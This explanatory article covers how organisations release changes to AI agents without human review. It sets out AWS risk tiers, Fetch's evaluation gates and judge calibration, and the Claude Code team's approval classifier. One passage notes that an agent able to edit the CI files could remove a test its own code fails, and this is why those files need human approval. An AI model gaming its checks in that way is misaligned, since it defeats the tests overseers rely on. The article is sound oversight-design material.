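# Shipping changes to AI agents without a human reviewer: risk tiers, release criteria and evidence

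## What it means to ship an agent change without a reviewer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, calling software tools and using the results to choose what to do next. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and prepare insurance paperwork, and they often change these agents. An agent change is any edit that can alter what the agent does, such as rewording an instruction, connecting a new tool, raising a spending limit or switching to a newer model.

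Software teams have long had a human reviewer, someone other than the author, read and approve a change before it ships. Automated checks inform the reviewer's decision. Some organisations now ship certain agent changes based on those checks alone. Whether that is wise depends on what the checks measure and how much harm a bad change can do before someone notices and undoes it.

### The parts of an agent

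Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides an agent into the model and the harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Evaluating an agent means evaluating both together.

The harness has several parts. The system prompt holds instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as an order lookup, and permissions set which tools it may use, on whose data and up to what amount. Memory carries notes from one session to the next. Retrieval searches for documents, such as the current refund policy, and gives them to the model. Ordinary code connects these parts.

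An edit to any of these parts can change behaviour, because the model works from its whole input at once and its output at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Anthropic's teaching material for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example. An insurer keeps a file of standing instructions for the agent, and one line forbids it to log the bodies of requests and responses. An engineer trims the file to fit on a page and drops that line, which looks redundant because another safeguard already keeps fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. When the agent next adds debug logging to the claim-status service, it logs the whole response. The safeguard lets the response through because none of its fields are tagged, but one is a free-text field that, in the test case, contains a customer's name and telephone number. Of the five automated checks, only the one that looks for response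 bodies in the logs fails.

An agent can also start to behave differently when nobody has edited it. Retrieval often compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) covers a webinar that raised drift in meanings and embeddings as a source of significant errors.

The model is the part of an agent that an organisation controls least, because it usually belongs to someone else. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, and 17 of them relied on closed models from a supplier. Teams tune their prompts and tests to the behaviour of one model, so switching to a newer and more capable model can break a working agent. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for that reason.

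A supplier can also switch the model if the organisation requests it by a general name rather than a dated version. The agent then behaves differently, but its code repository hasn't changed, so there is no edit for a reviewer to read or for a gate (a check that a change must pass before it moves to the next stage) to stop. Fixing the version helps for as long as the supplier keeps that version available. Beyond that, the organisation has to run scheduled tests to find such changes. Anthropic's example test suite runs every night as well as on each edit.

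### A refund agent and five changes to it

Customer service was the most common main use of agents, at 26.5% of respondents, in *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents. The example here is an invented customer service agent for an online shop. It looks up orders, checks customers' identity, reads the refund policy and pays refunds of up to $100 on its own. Larger refunds go to an employee. The shop has five changes to the agent waiting for release.

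| Change | What the shop edits | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "Refuse requests outside the policy" becomes "If a request falls outside the policy, look for a way to help" | The agent pays refunds that the policy forbids |
| Reply-length limit | A new instruction caps replies at 80 words | The agent leaves out a deadline that the customer needed to know |
| New tool | The agent can now change a delivery address | A fraudster diverts another customer's parcel |
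| Higher refund limit | $100 becomes $500 | A single mistake can cost five times as much |
| New model | The supplier's newer model replaces the old one | Any of the above, or something nobody thought to test |

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. For example, the refund limit is one number in a settings file. Raising it from $100 to $500 won't necessarily make the agent err more often, but it can make errors more expensive, and it removes the employee from every refund between those amounts.

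### From edit to rollback

In a typical release pipeline, the prompt edit starts as a pull request, a proposed change to the code repository that waits for checks and approval. Next comes offline evaluation, in which a program runs the agent with its new prompt on stored test cases and scores the results before the change reaches any customer. Anthropic gives an illustrative case in which the agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the final records show the ticket closed and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. A model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, rates whether the agent showed empathy and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

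These checks would catch the new wording only if some of the stored customers have no right to a refund. Anthropic advises teams to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

If the scores pass the gate, the human reviewer reads the edit and the results and approves the change, which then merges into the main version. A staged rollout first sends it to a small group called the canary, perhaps one conversation in a hundred, and keeps it there for a fixed soak period before widening. During the rollout, the shop monitors refunds per conversation, complaints and errors. If these worsen, it performs a rollback, which returns customers to the old prompt but doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid. A feature flag, a switch that turns a change off without a new release, makes the rollback quick.

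Without a reviewer, safety therefore depends more on the other steps, including monitoring, which is often weak. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* surveyed 157 organisations with at least 100 employees in June 2026. It found that 51% monitored only whether their agent was functioning, while 23% monitored whether its answers were right. Monitoring only speed and uptime would miss a forbidden refund if the agent paid it quickly and without an error message.

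### Evaluation scores as noisy samples

An ordinary software test gives the same answer every time. If a function that adds sales tax returned the right total yesterday and a wrong one today, a change has broken it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent has a success rate on each test case, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. It may pass a case on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even if nothing has changed. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time.

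*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much this randomness changes an overall score by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. One agent's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed. Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls random choice, to zero did not remove the spread, because the software and hardware that run the model also introduce small variations. Runs diverged early, often within the first few per cent of their text, and produced different solutions.

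Those agents solved at best about two thirds of their tasks, and scores vary most by chance near the middle of the scale. A suite of regression tests, which check that the agent can still do what it did before, should score near 100% and vary less. But a strict pass rule magnifies the variation that remains. Suppose the shop has 40 cases, the agent passes each one 99% of the time, and the release gate requires all 40 to pass. An edit that had no effect on the agent would then fail the gate in about one run out of three.

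The stored cases are a sample of what customers might ask. Anthropic's statistical advice treats test questions as draws from a larger "question universe" and puts a 95% confidence interval around the average score, extending 1.96 standard errors on either side. Twenty cases about late parcels carry less information than twenty unrelated complaints, so a suite full of near-duplicates needs a wider interval. Ruling out a small drop in quality can take far more cases than the 20 to 50 that Anthropic suggests teams start with.

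Repeating a test reduces random error but not a judge's bias. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that the same model judge makes different mistakes on successive versions of an agent. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of coding agents. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions, and in eight, the judge's scores alone indicated an upgrade that running the code could not establish. On customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it marked down a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignores. A shop that ran its refund cases a thousand times with such a judge would get a precise but wrong result. Li recommends auditing current outputs rather than releasing on a judge's scores alone.

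### Three meanings of "no human reviewer"

Companies use "without a reviewer" to describe quite different arrangements. Sometimes the author alone decides. For example, an engineer rewords a refund prompt, waits for the checks to pass and merges the edit. A person has still made the decision and can answer for it, but the only person who has read the change was already convinced of it.

In other setups, an AI reviewer reads the edit, perhaps along with the test results, and its approval satisfies the rule that someone other than the author must agree. Unlike a fixed threshold, it can object to a problem that no stored test covers. It may also make the kind of mistakes that Li found in model judges.

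Under full automation, the pipeline promotes a change once its metrics meet set thresholds, without anyone approving it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for a multi-agent marketing assistant. It promoted a new build only if the assistant succeeded on at least 80% of test cases, kept track of context in 90% of its multi-turn research tasks, passed 95% of safety tests, cited sources in 80% of the answers that needed them, and gave 95% of its responses within 15 seconds. The gate rejected a build if any score fell below 70% of its target and held narrow misses for engineers to examine, so people still handled the doubtful cases. It rejected two builds over 38 runs and more than 20 releases. The gate ran in an internal staging environment, so the study is good evidence that such a gate can operate but weak evidence of how well the releases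 would serve customers.

Approving a change also differs from approving an action. If the refund agent proposes to pay $400 and an employee presses "yes", the employee has approved one action at run time. A manager who agrees to raise the limit to $500 has approved a change, which applies to every later conversation and means that many of them no longer need the employee's approval. People use "human in the loop" for both, but a company can approve every large refund by hand and still ship every prompt edit without review.

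### Arguments for removing the reviewer and for keeping one

The main reason to remove the reviewer is that coding agents can produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. The number of daily changes has grown at Anthropic, among other places. The panel in InfoQ's *AI-Assisted Software Delivery* (2026) discussed the resulting bottlenecks in testing, security and code review. Review also delays fixes. If the refund agent is quoting a wrong deadline, it keeps giving wrong answers while the correction waits in a queue.

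The reviewer may also contribute less than the approval suggests. Someone who approves forty changes a day will read few of them closely. Even careful reading has limits, because the text of a prompt edit does not show how it will change the agent's behavior. In Anthropic's insurance example, an automated check caught the deletion, which a sensible colleague could easily have approved.

Automated checks, however, cover only what someone thought to measure. In Maiorano's analysis, without the citation threshold, the remaining four would have promoted both builds that the full gate rejected. Many organisations have much less evidence to rely on. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 56% of IT professionals could not measure the quality of their agents' output. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues,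 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Their practices ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised evaluation, and some teams collected plenty of data but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval step or the model. A reviewer who knows the refund business might ask something no test covers, such as what customers will do once they learn that the agent looks for ways to help.

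Much of the dispute depends on how often a reviewer stops a bad change that has already passed every automated check. An organisation can count these cases in its own records before deciding whether to ship without a reviewer.

Shipping without a reviewer may also leave no one accountable for a change. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) covers a study of 101 US quality and technology leaders by the testing company QualiZeal and the analyst firm HFS Research. Among enterprises with AI in production, 37% had no named function accountable for its quality. In those enterprises, the reviewer may be the only person who can be asked why a change went out. A company could fix this by naming an owner for each agent and its gates, without requiring the owner to read every edit.

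### How many teams still rely on people

The newest figures come from a VentureBeat survey of 140 respondents in August 2026. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 27% already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation. Another 20% were building towards this within a year, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, and 16% had no autonomous agents. In VentureBeat's June figures, 34% already allowed it, 33% were building towards it and 22% ruled it out.

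The share of organisations building towards unreviewed changes fell by thirteen points, while the share already allowing them fell by seven, which chance could explain in samples of this size. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the two groups combined fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. VentureBeat recruited a different, self-selected group each time, so some of the drop may reflect who answered, although it also appeared among final purchasing decision-makers (88% to 61%).

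In June VentureBeat asked whether organisations would let an autonomous agent deploy "a code or system change" on automated results alone. The question covers agents that ship code to other systems as well as changes to the agents themselves, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how companies treat changes to agents, such as a new refund prompt.

In August, 61% of respondents that run evaluations before deployment had seen at least one agent or feature pass internal tests and then fail customers within the past year. VentureBeat's June figure was 50% of all respondents, or about 54% of those that run such evaluations. Only 5% in June fully trusted automated evaluation. These figures count organisations, so they don't give a failure rate per change. They also don't show whether a human reviewer had approved the agents or features that failed.

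In field research from 2025, Pan and colleagues asked practitioners with deployed agents how they evaluate them. Of the 31 who answered, 74% used human checks, 52% model judges and 42% fixed rules, with more than one choice allowed. With so few answers, the 74% could be off by about 15 points either way. The 74% also includes experts who verify an agent's output in daily use, such as engineers who carry out an outage-response agent's recommendations themselves, so it overstates how many teams require a reviewer before release. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed for the research had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

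In LangChain's survey, which received 1,340 responses, 59.8% reported using human review and 53.3% used model judges, while 52.4% ran offline evaluations on test sets. Among organisations with agents already in production, 22.8% did no evaluation at all, so if they released a change without a human reviewer, the agent's behaviour would not have been tested.

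## Amazon Web Services and Fetch: written rules for which changes need a person

A company that lets some changes skip human review needs a rule for deciding which ones. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes one as advice to customers who build agents. Fetch, whose app rewards shoppers for scanning their receipts, has published the rules its engineers wrote for their own shopping assistant.

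### The three AWS tiers

AWS's Agentic AI Lens is a collection of recommended practices for agents. One of them, *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* ("SME" stands for subject-matter expert), sets out three risk tiers.

| Tier | Changes in it | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings and similar edits | Automated validation only |
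| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, structural prompt changes, model parameters | Automated validation and peer review |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, changes to guardrails | Automated validation and approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

Model parameters are settings such as the temperature. Guardrails are rules or filters that stop forbidden inputs, answers or actions.

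Every tier starts with automated validation, which consists of evaluation scores, regression tests, security scans and performance benchmarks. A change that fails any of these never reaches a reviewer.

AWS warns against using the same process for every change. Under a light process, a new tool gets no more scrutiny than a reworded sentence. Requiring a person to approve everything creates a queue that engineers learn to get around. Approvers also need written criteria, or they will decide similar cases differently. Validation should continue after release because an agent's quality can decline later.

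AWS recommends a time limit on approvals, because a change that waits for days may get dropped or be released by another route. When the limit expires, a higher-risk change goes to a backup approver and a low-risk change may be approved automatically. It is unclear which low-risk changes this covers, since Tier 1 changes don't need an approver. If AWS means the milder Tier 2 changes, an edit that should have had peer review could ship without it because the reviewer didn't respond in time.

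If a change passes every check and still goes wrong, the AWS default is to roll it back automatically when quality measurements after release cross a set threshold. People can also start a rollback by hand. Teams should test the procedure every quarter, or they may discover during an incident that it doesn't work.

Automatic rollback needs a measure of quality in live use, which few of the organisations in VentureBeat's June survey had. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* places automatic rollback, and gates that block a release when accuracy falls, at the fourth of five maturity levels. A company at a lower level could quickly copy the tiers into its own rules, but its Tier 1 changes would then ship with no reviewer and poor checks.

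AWS publishes no outcome data with this guidance, such as how often changes in each tier caused incidents or how many bad changes the approvers stopped. AWS writes in its *Conclusion* to the lens that the practices represent "the collective experience of teams who have navigated these challenges in production", so the tiers are best read as experienced engineers' reasoning about risk. AWS also sells the evaluation tools it recommends, and Amazon has added human checks of its own after outages.

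### Sorting the shop's five changes

| Change | AWS tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 1, 2 or 3 | The edit is short, but it weakens a rule about refusing refunds, which may count as a guardrail |
| Reply-length limit | 1 or 2 | It adds one line, and a new instruction may or may not count as a structural change |
| New tool | 2 or 3 | AWS doesn't define a "category" of tool |
| Higher refund limit | 3 | The agent gains the power to pay larger sums alone |
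| New model | 3 | AWS lists model changes |

The scheme works well for the last two. Raising the refund limit is a tiny edit, but AWS requires the technical lead and the business owner to agree to it. The delivery-address tool is harder to classify. The agent can already pay refunds, so the shop could treat this as one more tool for acting on orders, but it could equally treat redirecting parcels as a new kind of power.

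Prompt edits are the hardest changes to assign to a tier. AWS limits Tier 1 to edits that "can't materially alter agent behavior", so someone has to predict an edit's effect before it is tested. AWS doesn't say who, and in practice the edit's author would often decide. AWS tells organisations to spell out the criteria for each tier, but its own criterion for prompt edits is only that they be "minor". An engineer could honestly call the 80-word limit minor, yet a line limiting the length of replies lowered coding scores in Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

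New wording can pass the automated checks and still mishandle some requests. A pass means only that no score fell below its threshold, and the stored cases may not include those requests.

The Tier 1 test also misses harm that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour. A change to logging can leave every answer the same but write customers' names and phone numbers to a file that the whole engineering department can read.

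Other AWS advice is stricter about prompts. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* lists "treating prompt changes as too small to require review" as a mistake, because small edits add up to drift that nobody is responsible for. Under its process, each prompt goes through draft, review, active use and archive, and the review stage includes peer review. Separate AWS guidance on secure development calls for the same peer review of production prompt changes as of code. A customer who followed all this advice would have little left in Tier 1 except logging edits.

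### What blocks a release at Fetch

Fetch's assistant has several sub-agents, each handling an area such as shopping or customer support. Before Fetch wrote its rules, running the model judges was optional, and whoever merged a change in effect decided to release it. Fetch's *Agent CI/CD Pipeline* replaces this with three gates. The first applies before a change merges and uses stored test cases. The second applies before the change reaches its first users and adds recent real conversations, for a total of about 200 cases. The third applies before the change reaches everyone and adds adversarial cases, for a total of 500 to 1,000.

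A poor score from a safety judge blocks the change at all three gates. These judges look for problems such as restricted topics and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk the assistant out of its rules. Quality judges rate things like the helpfulness of a response. By default, a poor score from one of them only triggers a warning before the merge, but it blocks the change at the two later gates. Fetch's specification isn't fully consistent on this, since one of its acceptance tests blocks the merge if any judge's score is below its threshold.

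Each judge has a floor, which is the lowest acceptable score, and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable drop from the average of the last three runs on the main version. Fetch intends the floor to catch catastrophic drops and the tolerance to catch gradual drift. A slow enough decline can still stay within the tolerance. Suppose the floor is 0.60, the tolerance is 0.05 and the score starts at 0.80. If every release lowers the score by 0.02, each new score is at most 0.04 below the average of the previous three, so the tolerance never blocks a release. After ten releases the score is 0.60, and the floor blocks the eleventh.

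Fetch decides which gates apply to a change by which files it touches. Edits to prompts, judges and the agent's core code go through all three gates, edits to ordinary settings files go through only the first, and edits to documentation and build files go through none. A program can apply this rule without anyone judging how important the edit is. But if the refund shop copied this rule and kept its refund limit in an ordinary settings file, raising the limit to $500 would go through just the first gate, where quality judges only warn. The exempt files also include the one where Python projects usually list their outside libraries, so a library upgrade could change the agent without triggering an evaluation.

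To skip the two later gates, authors must write a justification and get the reviewer's agreement. Fetch logs all exceptions and audits them quarterly.

### What Fetch leaves to people

Fetch leaves more decisions to people than AWS does. Fetch's *Agent Variant CI/CD + Experiment-Gated Rollout* requires the platform team, which runs the shared software, to review edits to the shared parts of a prompt. Edits to a product team's own parts need that team's approval and a second review by the platform team. An operator also has to start each expansion of a rollout, because Fetch ruled out automatic promotion, for example after a day without errors.

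A change that alters only the copy may go to all eligible users at once if a feature flag can switch it off. It skips the two later gates, so under the default settings a drop in quality produces only a warning. The reviewer who reads that warning may be the last person able to stop a worse prompt before it reaches all those users.

Fetch, like AWS, has difficulty defining a small change. Fetch's *Sub-Agent Lifecycle (dev → test → promote → rollback)* defines a major change as a different model, an added or removed prompt section, or a change to the tool list. Each major change creates a new version of the sub-agent, which must pass every gate. The planned check compares the model, tool list and list of prompt sections before and after an edit, so it would catch a new tool but not a reworded sentence inside an existing section. Fetch counts typo fixes and tuning adjustments as minor, although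 AWS puts changes to model parameters in Tier 2. Fetch acknowledges that too broad a definition of "major" would cause needless retesting and too narrow a definition would miss regressions.

Fetch gives its clearest reasons for keeping a person involved in the rules that cover its judges. A judge scores answers against a rubric, a written description of what deserves a high or low score. Under Fetch's *Eval Gate Operations*, an author who makes a major change to a rubric must tick a box confirming that the team has reset the thresholds or scheduled the work. Fetch considered having a program detect major changes but decided against it for now, because the program would flag harmless rewording or miss a small edit that greatly changes the meaning. For instance, adding the five words "unless the customer is upset" to a rubric about refund policy could change a large share of the scores, while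 reordering the whole rubric might change none.

Running an edited judge reveals more than comparing its text before and after the edit. Fetch's *Eval Foundation* describes a plan to rescore a set of test cases whenever someone edits a judge, and to compare the spread of scores with the one from the last calibration using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible score, this measure multiplies the new share of cases by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. It is zero if the two spreads match. If a judge passed 90% of cases before and passes 80% now, the divergence is about 0.04; if it now passes 50%, the divergence is about 0.51. The divergence is also zero if the judge still passes 90% of cases but not the same ones. Fetch treats a high value as a warning that the rubric may need revision.

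The refund shop could apply this idea to its agent by running the old and new wording on the same customers, several times each, and comparing the refunds case by case. AWS already has the automated checks run before a person reviews a change, so the shop could wait for those results before assigning a tier, and put a wording edit in Tier 1 only if the results supported it.

The judges also need checking against people. In April 2026 Fetch compared its judges' scores with human ratings of 301 real conversations and found that ten of the twelve judges were inverted, meaning their scores tended to fall as the human ratings rose. A gate that relied on such a judge would favour the worse version of the agent. Fetch has since repaired judges and requires a check for inversion at least every quarter. The result depends on the human raters agreeing with one another, and Fetch now wants that agreement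 measured before it accepts a new round of ratings. These judges were already in use when Fetch checked them, so the finding is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to ship Tier 1 changes on automated scores alone.

### Why a safety breach cuts traffic to zero

Fetch continues to score the assistant after release. If a safety judge's score falls below its floor, the rules call for an automatic cut in the affected component's share of traffic to 0% and an alert to the on-call engineer. If a quality judge's score falls below its floor, the team gets a message and must look into it within 24 hours. Fetch reasons that a drop in quality "does not justify a 3am response".

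The safety response reduces traffic to the new version instead of rolling it back, because the judge may be wrong. If an operator finds that the alarm was false, they can raise the share of traffic again. A rollback at Fetch is final for that version, so engineers who want to bring the change back must create a new version and take it through all the gates. Fetch therefore automates the ramp-down, which is easy to undo, and leaves the rollback to a person who has looked at the evidence. A false alarm leaves some users without a new feature for a few hours, while a real safety failure could do harm for as long as the version stays live.

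AWS makes automatic rollback the default for breaches of quality thresholds too. This protects customers from poor answers sooner, but it relies more on the quality judges. A judge that is noisy, or that scores good answers below bad ones, could keep triggering rollbacks of good releases.

The automatic ramp-down depends on software that Fetch had not finished when it published the rules. Until that software is ready, an operator who receives the alert does the ramp-down by hand with a feature flag, so the speed of the response depends on how quickly that person acts.

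### Sorting by type or by possible harm

AWS and Fetch both sort changes mainly by type. The main advantage is that people can check the type from the edit itself. Two engineers will usually agree on whether a change replaces the model, and a program can often tell too, so an author in a hurry has little room to dispute the type.

The alternative is to ask how much harm a change could do, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and how many people the change reaches. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* applies some of these tests to a running agent's individual actions. It lets the agent take low-risk, reversible actions alone, requires the agent to notify an operator about medium-risk ones, and holds high-risk or irreversible ones for approval. These tests are easier to apply to an action than to a change. An employee who approves a $400 refund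 knows the amount, but the harm from a prompt edit depends on thousands of conversations that haven't happened yet.

The number of conversations a change affects can matter more than the size of each mistake. Suppose 300 of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations involve a request for a refund outside the policy. If the new wording leads the agent to pay one in five of those, at an average of $50, the shop loses $3,000 a day. Suppose also that 40 refund requests a day fall between $100 and $500, averaging $250, and that raising the limit leads the agent to wrongly pay 5% of them. That costs $500 a day. The refund limit is clearly Tier 3 and an engineer might place the wording edit in Tier 1, but on these invented figures the wording edit loses six times as much money.

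A staged rollout reduces the reach of any change. With a 1% canary, the wording edit would cost about $30 a day, but the shop could easily miss the problem because the edit would produce only about four bad refunds a week.

The reversibility test puts the delivery-address tool in the top tier regardless of how the shop defines a "category". The shop can remove the tool in minutes but can't retrieve a parcel that a fraudster has already collected.

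Sorting changes by harm also has a weakness, because someone has to foresee the harm. The engineer who added the reply-length limit probably would not have thought of the missing deadline. Engineers also have a reason to rate their own changes as low-harm, and a colleague can't disprove the rating by reading the edit.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* combines the two approaches. It classifies each change by technical scope (prompt, tool, model or architecture) and business impact (none, minor adjustment, significant process change or compliance-affecting). Together, these determine the approvals, documentation and testing. The refund wording would be modest in scope but high in impact, because it changes who gets a refund. AWS leaves each organisation to fill in the matrix and doesn't include reversibility or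 reach, so the shop would have to add them. A sensible version would use the type of change to set the minimum tier and let the possible harm only raise it, so that an author who underestimated the harm couldn't put a model change in Tier 1.

AWS also advises teams to track the number of changes and how long approvals take, and to revise a process that is too slow or catches too few problems. The shop could add each tier's revert rate, the share of merged changes that it later undid. If it reverted unreviewed wording edits as often as Tier 2 changes, it would have good reason to send wording edits to a reviewer.

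## The Claude Code team: a classifier that asks for no approver, one or two

The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs each change through a classifier, a program that determines from the change itself whether no one, one person or two people must approve it. AWS's tiers instead depend on someone's judgement of an edit, and Fetch's gates depend on which files the edit touches.

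Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the product it powers. In Anthropic's monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects, changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes per change, reading 30,000 changes would take more than 300 people a full working day. Claude Code has a separate repository, but Wang describes heavy pressure there too.

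### The goal and the measures

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved and no rise in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a pull request opened by an engineer meets the goal only if no colleague approves it. In effect, the team is trying to ship most changes without a human reviewer. The goal covers the command-line tool and the desktop, web and mobile apps.

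The team measures human time by tracking approvals per pull request, comments by people, and how long each pull request waits for a person. It looks at both the median and the 95th percentile for approvals. If 60 of every 100 pull requests merged with no approval and the other 40 each needed three, the median would be zero but the 95th percentile would be three.

Revert and incident rates are the guardrail, because time saved on review is no gain if engineers spend it repairing what bad code breaks. It also matters that the team started to minimise human review time only once its automated reviews were thorough and covered most changes.

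### Four checks before approval

Most review now happens before a pull request exists. An engineer gives Claude a check it can run, such as tests, a build or a comparison of a screenshot with the design, and asks it to show the output. A second agent then reviews the diff (the lines added and removed) without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it is less likely to repeat a mistaken assumption from that conversation.

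Opening the pull request starts the required tests, known as continuous integration (CI), and the change can't merge unless they all pass. CI checks the code's style and data types, tests it on each platform, and builds and packages the product.

In the AI review that follows, several agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. Anthropic sells a version of this reviewer. According to InfoQ (2026), it assigns more agents to larger and more complex changes and takes about 20 minutes on average. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. The increase doesn't show how many of those comments prevented a fault.

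Voting reduces false alarms, which matters because engineers soon ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. But the voting agents consider only the bugs that the searching agents report, so they can't catch a bug that every searching agent missed.

A separate security review follows, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. The team's AI reviewer therefore has more power than the standard product customers get, whose findings neither approve nor block a pull request, according to Anthropic's documentation.

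Agents also do much of the repair work. Osmani (2026), who co-wrote the team's account with Wang, explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that when a reviewer finds an issue, an agent on the team can fix it before the author returns to the pull request. Anthropic has since turned some of this work into a product, Claude Ship. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a set of agents that review pull requests. Claude can therefore write a change, find a problem in it and fix the problem before any person has looked at the code.

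### How the classifier sets the number of approvers

The classifier sets how many people must approve a change. A documentation change needs no approver and a high-risk change needs two, according to *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on the process. The tier depends on the change, not its author, so a senior engineer can't skip approval because of a good reputation.

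Some files always need a person's approval, including billing code, the auto-updater and the CI files, as the developer paddo notes in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026). A billing error costs customers money. A broken auto-updater could prevent a fix from reaching users. The CI files define the required tests, so an agent that could edit them freely could remove a test that its own code fails. On this team an agent's approval never counts as a person's, whereas the policy file in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a product for customers, can let Claude approve some changes.

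The classifier has no deadline to meet, unlike the people who would often sort their own prompt edits under AWS's scheme, but it still has to predict from the text of a change how much harm the change could do. Its more serious error is to rate a dangerous change too low, because then nobody except the author has to look at it. Rating a harmless change too high takes only a few minutes of a colleague's time.

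Small edits to fragile code are a likely source of such errors. claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, doubts that a classifier should be the main gate, because an author's record and knowledge of a subsystem usually matter, and because a change can look small but depend on fragile old code. The second reason is more serious for this team, since an author's record is less informative when Claude writes nine tenths of the code, while a file that has caused three incidents is probably more dangerous than one that has caused none. A team could give the classifier each file's incident history without favouring any engineer.

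The refund shop could copy the rule about files quite easily for its refund limit. If it kept the limit in a file that always needs a person's approval, raising it to $500 would never depend on the classifier. Prompts are harder. If the shop put every prompt file on the list, a colleague would have to approve each typo fix, but if it left them off, it would rely on the classifier to recognise that "look for a way to help" loosens the refund policy.

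The required tests wouldn't show how the new wording affects customers either, because the program would still build and pass its type checks. The AI reviewer could object to the wording, but only by guessing at that effect. To use this process for prompt changes, the shop would have to add an offline evaluation.

### From merge to rollback

Each approved change enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest main version with the change applied. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. For example, one engineer renames a function while another adds code that calls it by its old name. Both pull requests pass their tests, and the fault appears only when the queue combines them.

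After the merge, the change sits behind a feature flag and Anthropic's employees, a large test group, use it first. O'Reilly reports that the whole company was using Claude Code within two months of its creator sharing it, and that employees discuss it in an internal feedback channel. But employees of an AI company may give clearer instructions than the average customer and run the agent on different projects, so some faults won't appear until the public release. Three regressions reached customers in the spring of 2026 despite the checks then in place.

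Each new public version goes first to users on the "latest" channel and later to those on the "stable" channel. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems. They can switch off a flag, revert a broken build, or "fix forward" by releasing a correction on top of the faulty version.

The team's rule on responsibility is "You land it, you own it", so the author must answer for a change even when it needs no approver. However, an author who owns dozens of agent-written changes a week may not know any of them well.

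The argument for leaving people out relies heavily on fast recovery. Wang describes each layer as catching some problems and missing others, and rollback handles whatever gets through all of them. That works for a crash or a broken button, which users report within hours and engineers can fix in minutes by undoing the change. It works less well when a fault is hard to notice or does something a rollback can't reverse, such as deleting a customer's files.

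### Three rounds of review and a test for the reviewer

An AI reviewer that can block a merge can also delay it indefinitely. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. The reviewer found a problem, an agent changed the code, and the reviewer found another. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that the reviewer mostly reviewed code that predated the change.

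The team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A limit is necessary because the reviewer may keep objecting whatever the state of the code. If it raised a new objection in nine rounds out of ten regardless, a pull request would need ten rounds on average to get a clean result, and that result would mean very little. Extra rounds can also introduce bugs, because each fix is new code. In paddo's own uncapped process, a large pull request kept producing refund bugs, and paddo suspects that earlier fixes caused some of them.

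A cap also risks missing a real fault that a fourth round would have found. Asking the author to rethink the change is a sensible response. If a change still draws serious objections after three attempts, its design may be the problem, and a person is better placed to abandon a design than an agent told to fix each comment.

The team tests the reviewer much as other teams test an agent. It turns every past incident into a test case, paddo reports. The tests therefore target faults that have got past the checks. Anyone who changes the reviewer's prompt, tools or model must show that the change raises the score, or the team drops it. This is stricter than the usual rule that a change must not make things worse.

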